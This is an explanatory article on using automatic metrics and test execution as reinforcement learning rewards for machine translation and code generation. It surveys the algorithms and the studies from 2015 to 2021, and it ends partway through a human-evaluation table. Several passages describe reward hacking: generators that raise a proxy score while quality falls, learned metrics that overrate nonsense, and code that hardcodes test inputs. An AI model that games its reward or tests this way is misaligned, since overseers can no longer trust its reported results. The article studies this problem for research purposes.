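# Automatic quality scores as rewards: reinforcement learning for machine translation, code and unit tests

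## What is trained, what is scored and how the score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scorer gives that output a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm changes the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The model being trained is the *generator*, known in the field as the policy. Machine translation researchers have trained systems this way on automatic quality scores since 2015. Starting in 2022, others applied the method to models that write programs or unit tests, which are short programs that check other programs.

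A training run needs far more judgments than translators or programmers have time to make, so the rewards come from an automatic score, which takes little effort to compute. Training optimizes this score, which is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people want.

Most of the scores covered here were first used as evaluation metrics, to compare finished systems. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take generated text as input and return an estimate of its quality. Yet separate research communities study them, and by Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of the papers that either community cites come from the other.

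### One score for a string of choices

A generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source text and whatever it has already written, and then draws one. The probability of a whole translation *y* of a source *x* is the product of the probabilities at each step:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

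The scorer runs only after the text is complete. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scoring task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the output "I don't speak Spanish!", which is given a score of 25%. That score applies to the whole output and doesn't identify which words are wrong, such as "Spanish", or which are right, such as "don't speak".

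Ordinary supervised training avoids this problem. It raises the probability of each token in a human translation, given the correct tokens before it, so the generator has a target at every step. But Gehrmann points out that this training doesn't match later use, when the generator has to continue from its own tokens, including mistakes, and people judge the result by something other than next-token probability. Training on the score itself would remove the mismatch.

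Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each parameter would raise or lower the objective. The score provides no usable gradient for the generator's parameters because the generator samples tokens before the text is scored. If a parameter changes by a millionth, the generator will almost always write the same sentence and get the same score. Very occasionally a different word comes out and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. If the scorer runs a program and returns pass or fail, the scorer itself has no slope either.

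### The policy gradient

The way round is to optimise the average score in place of any single one. The objective is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x),

where θ stands for the generator's parameters and R for the reward. Suppose a source had only two possible outputs, a good one with reward 1 and probability *p*, and a bad one with reward 0. Every individual reward is 0 or 1, yet the expected reward is *p*, and *p* changes smoothly as the parameters change. Because the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, the gradient is also an average over samples:

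∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

This is the *policy gradient*. In practice, one samples outputs, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. The scorer only has to return a number, so it can be a black box. Two related methods recur in translation work. Minimum risk training lowers the expected loss over a sampled set of candidates. RAFT keeps the best-scoring of several samples and trains on it as if a human had written it.

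Raw rewards make the updates noisy. Some translation scorers run from −25 (terrible) to 0 (flawless), so the formula lowers the probability of every imperfect output in the batch, the good ones less than the bad. These updates average out correctly over enough samples, but in a batch of realistic size they waste much of the signal. The usual remedy is to replace the reward with an *advantage*, the reward minus the reward expected for that source. Outputs that score better than expected then become more likely, and the others less likely.

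### PPO and the KL penalty

Sampling from a large model is slow, which is a reason to take several update steps on each batch of samples. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that doing this with the plain policy gradient often produces "destructively large policy updates". Its algorithm, PPO, computes the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the sample was drawn, and clips that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2.

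If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and has a positive advantage, training raises its probability, but the objective stops growing past 0.12, so there is no incentive to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability and the incentive stops at 0.08. Clipping does not apply when an update has moved the token the wrong way. If its probability has fallen to 0.05 despite a positive advantage, the full unclipped term applies and pushes it back up. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the update, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy ended up far worse than random.

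They also tried a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it did somewhat worse than clipping (0.74 at best). Their version compared the new policy with the one just before the update. In training language models, the *KL penalty* usually compares the generator instead with a fixed copy of itself from before reinforcement learning began, and the deduction grows with the distance between them. In the simplest form, the deduction for an output is β times the natural logarithm of how much more probable the output has become, so if an output is now a hundred times as likely as at the start, the deduction is 4.6β.

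Clipping alone would not keep the generator close to the starting model, because it limits the size of each step and many small steps can still add up to a large change. The total change matters because a scorer's judgments are most likely to hold for text like the starting model's. Further from that model, the reward may keep rising while quality falls, which is called *overoptimisation*. β has to be chosen by trial, since the penalty has no effect if β is too small and prevents the generator from learning if β is too large.

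### GRPO, with four translations

PPO needs an estimate of the expected reward, and gets it from a second network, the value model or critic, which it trains alongside the generator. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

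*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the full formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Suppose the generator produces four translations of one sentence, and a scorer with a range of −25 to 0 rates them as follows.

| Translation | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| B | −3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| C | −3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| D | −8 | −4 | −1.71 |

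The mean is −4. The squared deviations are 4, 1, 1 and 16, which average 5.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.35. Dividing each deviation from the mean by 2.35 gives the last column. Training then raises the probability of every token in A, B and C and lowers that of every token in D, including the correct ones. B and C become more likely, although both were penalized for errors, because D's low score brings the mean below their scores.

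Dropping the critic saves memory, since only the generator and its frozen starting copy remain. The drawback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO does. In *Mending the Holes* (2026), Liu, Ouyang and colleagues used GRPO to train translation models for 101 languages. They drew eight translations per sentence, clipped at 0.2 and set β to 0.01.

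If the scorer rates every translation of a given sentence two points too high, the advantages do not change, because a constant error cancels out in the formula. But the formula magnifies small differences. Rewards of −2.9, −3.0, −3.0 and −3.1 yield advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a gap of a tenth of a point, well inside the error of any existing scorer, affects the update almost as much as the gap of several points in the table. Equal rewards, which are very common with pass-or-fail scoring, give the model nothing to learn from. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that if all the samples solve a problem, or none does, every advantage is zero and only the KL term still acts. Its remedy was to collect samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and update the model only when the buffer held a full batch.

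GRPO needs a scorer that ranks several outputs for the same prompt correctly, with roughly the right spacing between their scores.

### Where translation scores come from

Learned scores are based on human ratings, most of which come from the shared tasks at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In *direct assessment* (DA), the oldest format still in use, raters who are often not professionals give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), professional translators mark each error and its severity, and the score is the total of the error weights. A minor error usually counts 1 and a major error 5, so lower totals are better, though many papers flip the sign. If an annotator marked "I" as a minor error and "Spanish" as a major one in the example above, the total would be 6. *Error span annotation* (ESA) combines the two formats: raters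 mark the errors and then choose a number from 0 to 100 themselves. WMT (2026) now uses a contrastive version of ESA in which the rater sees three systems' outputs at once.

Direct assessment (DA) ratings are the cheapest to collect, and *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) notes that they remain the most abundant training data for learned metrics. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) ratings are more exact but scarcer. In the public WMT data assembled for *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), DA covered nearly 50 language pairs and MQM covered seven.

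The best-known automatic score, BLEU, requires no training. It counts how many of the translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Such scores are transparent but easy to fool. Suppose the reference is "We don't speak Italian." The wrong output "I don't speak Spanish!" shares two of its four words with the reference, and the correct output "We do not speak any Italian" shares three of its six, which is also half. But the wrong output also shares a two-word sequence ("don't speak") and the correct one shares none, so the wrong output scores higher on word overlap.

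Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network that predicts the score a human rater would give. BLEURT compares the translation with a reference. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also takes the source as input, and has separate versions trained on DA scores, MQM scores and the amount of editing a translation needed. *Quality estimation* (QE) predicts quality from the source and the translation, without a reference. This greatly helps reinforcement learning in practice, because any text in the source language can be used for training, even if no one has translated it.

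*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes how to build such a model. The translation and the source are joined into one sequence and fed to a multilingual encoder, a network already trained on text in many languages to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. A weighted mix of the encoder's layers gives one such list for the whole pair, and a small network converts that list into a score ŷ. Training minimises ½(y − ŷ)², where y is the human rating. The team first trained the model on 657,000 DA ratings in 24 language pairs, with the references as extra input. They then fine-tuned it on both DA and MQM ratings, with only the source and translation as input. Their entry won the 2022 QE task by a clear margin. Its rank correlation with human DA scores was 0.572, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

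Newer models, including Google's MetricX since its 2024 version, can score a translation with or without a reference. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) trained one network to score a translation against the source, the reference or both, and to mark its errors.

| Score | Compares the translation with | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | a reference | counts matching words or characters |
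| BLEURT | a reference | network trained on human ratings |
| COMET | source and reference | network trained on human ratings |
| CometKiwi | source | network trained on human ratings |
| xCOMET, MetricX | source, with or without a reference | network trained on human ratings |

A reference translation makes little difference to how often MetricX-25 agrees with human raters, and agreement is not high either way. On the 2024 English–German data, Juraska and colleagues measured 55.5% agreement on pairs of translations with a reference and 54.8% without one.

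Evidence is mixed on how well QE models order translations of the same sentence, which GRPO depends on. Gehrmann tested whether models could pick the translation human raters had preferred from pairs that a benchmark classes as hard. CometKiwi, a small model from 2022, was correct on 86% of English–Chinese pairs, against 80% for GPT-4o, though it did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports a much weaker result. On lists of candidate translations with human ESA scores, the best CometKiwi model reached a Kendall correlation of 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian. Ties aside, that means it ordered about 53 or 54% of pairs correctly, where chance would give 50%. ESA ratings have existed only since 2024, so those candidates probably came from recent systems whose errors are subtler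 than those in CometKiwi's training data. That would explain the gap between the two results, but neither work tests it.

The results of WMT's 2026 evaluation task also count against the older learned metrics. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces the official figures, including a correlation over differences between translations. On that measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general language model that rated translations without a reference, reached 0.74. COMET's 2022 version reached 0.61, hardly better than chrF at 0.60, and CometKiwi reached 0.43. A year earlier, Lavie and colleagues had found that language models led only at ranking whole systems. For single passages, simple reference-based scores such as chrF beat both language models and trained metrics, which the organisers called surprising and could not fully explain. Much of the translation research from 2022 to 2025 used COMET-family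 models or MetricX as its reward.

### A unit test, and what can stand in for a rater

Code needs no such raters, or at least fewer of them, because a computer can run it. Here is a unit test in Python for a function that computes a median:

```python
def test_median_of_even_list():
    values = [4, 1, 3, 2]
    expected = 2.5
    result = median(values)
    assert result == expected
```

The first line names the test. The next two set up an input and the answer that a correct program must give. The fourth line calls `median`, the *focal method*, which is the code under test. The last line is the *assertion*, and the test fails if it is false. If a programmer forgot that a list of even length has two middle values and returned the lower one, `median` would return 2 here and the test would fail.

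Like a translation model, a model that writes unit tests chooses tokens in sequence and gets its reward at the end. The reward can come from a learned predictor, a fixed rule or running code, and these sources fail in different ways.

A learned predictor makes errors on kinds of translation that were rare in its training data. The rated translations come mostly from competent systems, which rarely produce outright nonsense, so builders of these models add artificial bad examples. Guerreiro and colleagues swapped in random sentences and repeated fragments up to ten times, and Juraska and colleagues included fluent but unrelated text and missing punctuation. Such a list can never be complete. Liu and colleagues show an English sentence that was translated into Korean instead of Chinese, and MetricX gave the translation −2.36 on its scale from −25 to 0, a very good score. A generator in training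 samples millions of tokens and will eventually produce output that the predictor overrates, and the update rule then makes that output more likely.

Fixed rules such as BLEU have no gaps of that kind, since anyone can work out in advance what they will reward. A rule for unit tests might require that the test call the focal method, contain an assertion and repeat none. Repeated assertions are a *test smell*, a pattern that makes test code harder to understand or maintain. A fixed rule can still reward a bad output because of what it leaves out. If the last line above were `assert result == result`, the test would still call `median` and contain one assertion, but it could not fail as long as `median` returned an ordinary number, even the wrong one.

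Execution comes closest to measuring what people want, and researchers often use the term "verifiable rewards" for rewards based on results that a machine can check in this way. It shows accurately what happened on the inputs tried, but those inputs may not be enough. A program containing the line `if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5` passes the test above and may be wrong for every other list. When a model is being trained to write tests, passing is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the test and the code agree. If `median` has the fault described earlier, a test that expects 2 will pass and the correct test will fail. Coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) and mutation score (the share of deliberately planted faults that they catch) measure more than whether a test passes.

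## Word-overlap scores as rewards for translation, 2015–2021

Early work on rewards for neural translation tried to fix the mismatch, described above, between supervised training and later use. The mismatch has two parts. First, the generator is not trained to continue from its own mistakes, a problem that Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Second, training penalises the generator word by word, while researchers judged whole translations by BLEU.

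A simple fix for exposure bias is to feed the generator some of its own words during training and keep the human translation as the target. But this can teach the generator to repeat words. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the generator has written "I took a walk". The fifth target word is still "walk", so the generator is trained to write "walk" twice. A reward for the whole sentence avoids this because it sets no target for any particular position.

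### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get the plain policy gradient to converge from a random start. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words or more and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random generator almost never writes anything that earns a reward. Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), therefore begins with ordinary supervised training, which on one data set narrowed the generator's uncertainty at each step from about 10,000 words to the equivalent of about 50.

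MIXER then gradually replaces supervised training with reinforcement learning, starting from the end of each sentence. In a 25-word sentence, for example, the first 22 words keep their supervised targets. The generator produces the last three, and the policy gradient updates those choices using the BLEU score of the result. After some passes through the data, the generator produces the last six words, then the last nine, and eventually the whole sentence.

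On German–English subtitles of TED talks, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. The simpler method, which feeds the generator its own words during training but uses faulty targets, reached 20.12. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from training on the generator's own words, and the reward added about 0.6 of a point.

The same work contains an early case in which training on one proxy lowered the score on another. For headline writing, Ranzato and colleagues trained one model on BLEU and another on ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output. The supervised model had a BLEU score of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised that to 9.32, while training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80, although both scores count overlaps with the same human headlines.

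### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, took a method from older statistical translation systems and applied it to neural ones. Minimum risk training (MRT) draws a set S of candidate translations for each source sentence and minimises their average loss:

risk = Σ Q(y | x) · Δ(y), summed over the candidates y in S

Q(y | x) = π(y | x)^α ÷ Σ π(y′ | x)^α, summed over the candidates y′ in S

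Δ is the loss, usually the negative of a sentence's BLEU score, so a lower number is better. Q rescales the generator's probabilities so that they add up to one within the set. Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with three candidates and four possible generators, which they assume can produce nothing else:

| Candidate | Loss | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 | Generator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
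| Best | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Worst | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Risk** | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

Generator 1 gives the worst candidate the highest probability. Its risk is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.50. Generator 3 ranks the candidates correctly, and Generator 4 lowers the risk further by concentrating probability on the best one.

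The gradient for each candidate is proportional to Q times the difference between its loss and the set's average loss. For Generator 1, the average loss is −0.50. The best candidate has a lower loss and becomes more likely, the worst has a higher loss and becomes less likely, and the middle one has exactly the average loss, so its gradient is zero. MRT compares each candidate with the others for the same sentence, much as GRPO does.

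The exponent α controls how much the generator's probabilities affect each candidate's weight. Shen and colleagues found that results depended heavily on α and settled on 0.005. This value almost removes the effect of the probabilities, since a candidate a million times as probable as another gets only about 7% more weight. They sampled up to 100 candidates per sentence and added the human translation to the set.

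"Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation" reports BLEU gains over supervised training of up to 7.2 points for Chinese–English, but 1.4 for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. It suggests two possible causes: the Chinese–English data had four human translations per sentence instead of one, and the two languages are further apart. Two evaluators compared 100 Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the minimum risk training version in 54% of cases and the supervised version in 22%, and the other in 53% and 25%.

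Any metric can supply the loss in MRT, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) later used MRT to probe metrics for faults. Shen and colleagues tried two alternatives to BLEU. One was TER, which measures how much editing would turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. Training on TER improved it from 60.85 to 53.83 but worsened NIST, a relative of BLEU on which higher is better, from 8.26 to 6.02. Training on BLEU improved all three scores and lowered TER slightly further, to 53.48. Judged by the other overlap scores, BLEU was the safest of these rewards, but those scores also depend on the reference's wording.

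### Google's test with human raters

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a much stronger generator. Google's researchers first trained it in the ordinary way for about six days on 96 graphics processors, then refined it by reinforcement learning for about three more days. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words, divides the count separately by the number of such sequences in the output and the number in the reference, and takes the smaller result.

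Like BLEU, GLEU scores the wrong translation above the correct one in the earlier Italian example. The wrong output, "I don't speak Spanish", scores 0.3 because three of its ten sequences match the reference. The correct "We do not speak any Italian" scores 0.17, with three matches out of eighteen. Such errors matter less when scores are averaged over millions of sentences, and the researchers found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU over a whole test set.

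Training subtracted the mean reward of 15 sampled translations of the same source sentence from each translation's reward, and kept a small supervised term in the objective for stability. Refinement with reinforcement learning raised English–French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. English–German BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data.

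Part of the French gain could also be achieved more simply, by changing how the system chose its translations. The system used *beam search*, which keeps several partial translations at each step and finally picks the best. The researchers added two corrections to the way it picks, one for length and one for source words left untranslated, which raised the unrefined model's development score from 30.3 to 31.4. The refined model scored 32.0 without the corrections and 32.2 with them. Refinement therefore added 1.7 points without the corrections but only 0.8 with them, presumably because training with the reward had already made the model less likely to drop parts of the source.

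The researchers then combined eight models of each kind and asked people to rate 500 English–French translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

Refinement with reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81, but the human rating fell by 0.02. The unrefined neural system had scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system, and its human rating was 0.59 higher. At that rate, the BLEU gain from refinement should have raised the rating by about 0.14. Google's researchers offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU did not match what people perceive as quality. They did not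 determine which was correct, but they thought the doubt serious enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

This was an early warning because the problem did not show in the BLEU scores. The refined system beat the best published BLEU score for English–French on a test set it had never seen, and only the human ratings gave reason to doubt that its translations had improved. The result does not contradict that of Shen and colleagues, whose evaluators judged a weaker generator with a far larger BLEU gain. In one of their examples, the supervised system left out "two senate" and wrote "chinese" twice. Correcting such errors would both raise the BLEU score and make the translation better for a reader. Once a generator makes few of them, more of what BLEU still penalises may be harmless differences in wording.

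### Ratings from people

If BLEU was a doubtful reward, human ratings could perhaps replace it. A translation service normally shows a user one translation, so it could collect a rating only for that one. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a player sees the payout only for the lever they pull. Early experiments simulated the ratings. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) made artificial ratings coarse, noisy and skewed to imitate human ones, and their system still improved on standard metrics.

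Real ratings were harder to use. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues used 148,000 star ratings from eBay users for about 69,000 translated product titles. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' stars. Training directly on the stars gave a BLEU score of 28.19, slightly below the starting 28.38, and training on randomised ratings gave the same score. The researchers also trained a network to predict the stars and used its predictions as rewards. The predicted reward rose by 1.49 points, but BLEU barely changed and TER worsened from 57.58 to 64.25. They attributed this to the network, which greatly overrated translations with major faults.

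Collecting human ratings more carefully helped. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 16 university students to rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and corrected for each rater's habits. A network trained on these ratings, with simulated scores as extra data, served as the reward. BLEU on TED talks rose from 27.0 to 28.1. With unlimited rewards computed from reference translations, the same generator reached 32.5, so the learned reward achieved about a fifth of that gain. The researchers said that nobody had yet used quality estimation to train a translation system directly.

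### The constant-reward control

By the end of the 2010s, many groups had reported BLEU gains from reinforcement learning. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether the reward had caused these gains. They doubted it because a trained translation model explores so little. Its distribution over next words is *peaked*, with nearly all the probability on a few words. Training typically samples between 1 and 20 words in each context and passes over the data at most 100 times. The policy gradient learns about a word only when it is sampled, and a better word with low probability may never be sampled.

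They tested this by simulating policy gradient training with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens with the highest starting probabilities earned 1, and the rest earned 0. When the target started in second place, it moved to first within 100,000 steps. When it started third or fourth, it did not reach first place, and when it started lower, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. In the real model, when the top-ranked token was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

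Training on samples from a peaked distribution also tends to make it more peaked, whatever the reward. Suppose one word has probability 0.9, another has 0.1, and both always earn a reward of 1. The first word is drawn nine times in ten, and each of those updates makes it slightly more likely. Drawing the second word makes the first less likely, by about nine times as much. The updates cancel over many draws, but the same context comes up only a few times in training, so the second word is often never drawn and the first ends up more likely.

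Choshen and colleagues therefore compared a BLEU-based reward with a constant one. Training a German–English system with the BLEU-based reward raised its BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, and training it with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, raised it to 30.72. A constant reward carries no information about quality, so it cannot have taught the system to translate better. They concluded that increased peakedness might explain at least part of such gains. In further support, the system stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero, although this normally speeds up learning.

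The control is strong evidence against this gain, which was only 0.42 points, but it is weaker evidence against larger gains, such as those Shen and colleagues reported.

Choshen and colleagues also proved that MRT, in the form most translation researchers used, is not guaranteed to maximise the expected reward. Because Q adds up to one within each sample, the method optimises a slightly different quantity. They proved this with an example that has three outputs and one parameter. The expected reward is highest, at 0.5625, when the parameter is 0.25, but MRT with two samples settles near 0.295, where the expected reward is 0.560. In simulation, MRT had much the same difficulty as the plain policy gradient in promoting low-ranked tokens, but it made the distribution only a little more peaked.

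### The reply

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, objected that the earlier tests had left out standard parts of the method and had given the model little to learn. They trained German–English models in two settings. In the first, reinforcement learning used the same TED-talk data as the supervised training before it. In the second, the model was first trained on a general translation corpus that WMT released in 2015, and reinforcement learning then had to adapt it to TED talks. BLEU was the reward and the test metric in both settings.

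| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, rewards rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| Policy gradient, average reward subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on TED references | – | 29.38 |

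In the new domain, an informative reward added between 2 and 7 points, and a constant reward added nothing. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that scores deteriorated under the constant reward, but all three runs ended at exactly the starting score, probably because the pair kept each run's best checkpoint and no later one beat the first. With a smaller learning rate, the constant reward added 0.09 points on average.

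Subtracting the average reward made a large difference, because BLEU is never negative and without a baseline even bad translations become more likely.

The output distribution became more peaked in all of these runs, but peakedness did not track BLEU. In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distribution most, raising the average probability of the top token by 0.52 while lowering that of the correct token by 0.12. Policy gradient with the average subtracted raised the top token's probability by 0.43 and the correct token's by 0.10.

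The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found small gains, at most about half a point, when reinforcement learning reused the data from the supervised stage. They thought this probably explained why a constant reward had done as well as BLEU in the earlier experiment by Choshen and colleagues. But a constant reward gained only 0.01 points in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's same-domain test, compared with 0.41 for Choshen and colleagues, and neither paper explains the difference. Together, the papers established that the generator can learn from the reward and that a gain of a few tenths of a point is poor evidence that it has.

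It remained less clear whether reinforcement learning can promote words that the generator rarely samples. In the same-domain test, more of the correct tokens moved up from the lowest ranks when Kiegeland and Kreutzer raised the temperature, which makes sampling more varied. In the new domain, however, a higher temperature reduced BLEU from 22.62 to 21.58, and a lower one raised it to 23.82.

Choshen's group followed up by testing the effect of vocabulary size in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022). They cut the target vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 tokens to 1,000 so that each token would come up more often. Across four language pairs, the average gain from MRT grew from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points, and more of the correct tokens rose from low ranks. This supports the original diagnosis, but a smaller vocabulary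 is not a practical remedy by itself, because the small-vocabulary models started with lower scores and still scored lower after training in all four pairs. The group got better results by keeping the full vocabulary and initializing the output layer with embeddings that place similar words close together.

The choice of algorithm also mattered more than the dispute had suggested. *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared several algorithms on nine translation tasks, always with BLEU as the reward. When the generator took the most probable token at each step, the supervised models averaged 25.9 BLEU, the plain policy gradient 25.8, PPO 26.4 and MRT 26.8. The paper's new algorithm, MAD, averaged 27.8. It normalises rewards over twelve translations of the same sentence, as GRPO would do two years later. PPO normalised rewards over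 a batch of different sentences, so translations of hard sentences tended to get negative rewards and translations of easy ones positive rewards, regardless of how well the generator had done. MAD also gives less weight to samples that are unusually probable or improbable, so normalisation may not account for its whole lead.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, linked exposure bias to hallucinations, which are translations that have little to do with the source. Hallucinations become more common when a system translates text unlike its training data. MRT reduced them, a benefit that an ordinary test set can miss. MRT may therefore be worth using even if it does not raise BLEU on familiar text. A rise in BLEU on such text is also not sufficient evidence of better translation.

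In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments, the generator learned to raise BLEU on TED talks by a large margin, but no human raters judged the translations, so it is unclear how much a reader would have noticed. Their table also shows that a BLEU reward has a narrow use, because BLEU requires a reference translation for every training sentence, and supervised training on those same references reached 29.38, more than two points above the best result from reinforcement learning.

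## Learned metrics as rewards, and the nonsense they can favour, 2021–2023

BLEU deducts as much for a harmless synonym as for a word that reverses the meaning, because neither matches the reference. Learned metrics were meant to tell the two apart. For *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on large amounts of text. They altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by replacing or dropping words, or by translating a passage into another language and back, which produced about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered text. They trained the model to predict several automatic comparisons of each pair, including BLEU and whether one version contradicts the other, and then fine-tuned it on human ratings. On translations into English from WMT's 2017 task, BLEURT's Kendall correlation with human ratings averaged 0.625, against 0.324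 for BLEU computed on single sentences. Ignoring ties, this means that BLEURT ranked about 81% of pairs of translations in the same order as the human ratings, and BLEU about 66%.

Learned metrics were also better than BLEU at comparing whole systems. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used Microsoft's human ratings of 2.3 million translated sentences to test how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters. COMET matched the human ranking for 83.4% of 3,344 pairs of systems, BLEURT for 80.0% and BLEU for 74.6%. The team recommended COMET and advised against using BLEU at all.

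Another reason to switch to a learned metric was that BLEU often gives the generator nothing to learn from. The candidates that beam search finds for one sentence often differ only in a few words that are absent from the reference, so BLEU gives them all the same score. A learned metric usually gives them different scores.

### BLEURT as the reward

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, fine-tuned four translation models on BLEURT, all of them translating into English. They wanted to know whether this would improve the translations or only teach the generator to exploit BERT with meaningless text. For each source sentence, the generator produced ten candidates and BLEURT scored them against the reference. The loss used only the best and the worst of the ten:

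loss = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

Here s is the generator's own score for a candidate and m is a margin. Training pushes the two scores apart until the best candidate leads by m, when the loss reaches zero. MRT would have needed the generator's probabilities for all ten candidates, which takes much more memory, and BLEURT had to fit on the same processors.

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
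|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

When Shu and colleagues trained on BLEURT, BLEURT rose for all four languages and BLEU fell for three. They describe the BLEURT gains as relative improvements of 11% to 80%, but zero is an arbitrary point on this version's scale, so the percentages mean little. The BLEURT scores of individual translations by the original models had a standard deviation of 0.48, so the gains were between 0.02 and 0.14 standard deviations. When the team trained on BLEU instead, BLEU rose by less than a point in every case.

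To test whether readers would notice, they hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three of the languages. Each pair of models was compared in 50 tasks per language, with three workers per task and the majority deciding. Workers chose the better translation on adequacy (whether it means the same thing), fluency, and coverage (whether it leaves anything out). The table gives the percentage of tasks won by the BLEURT-trained model, then by the original model. The rest were ties.

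| Source language | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21–19 | 17–20 | 23–12 |
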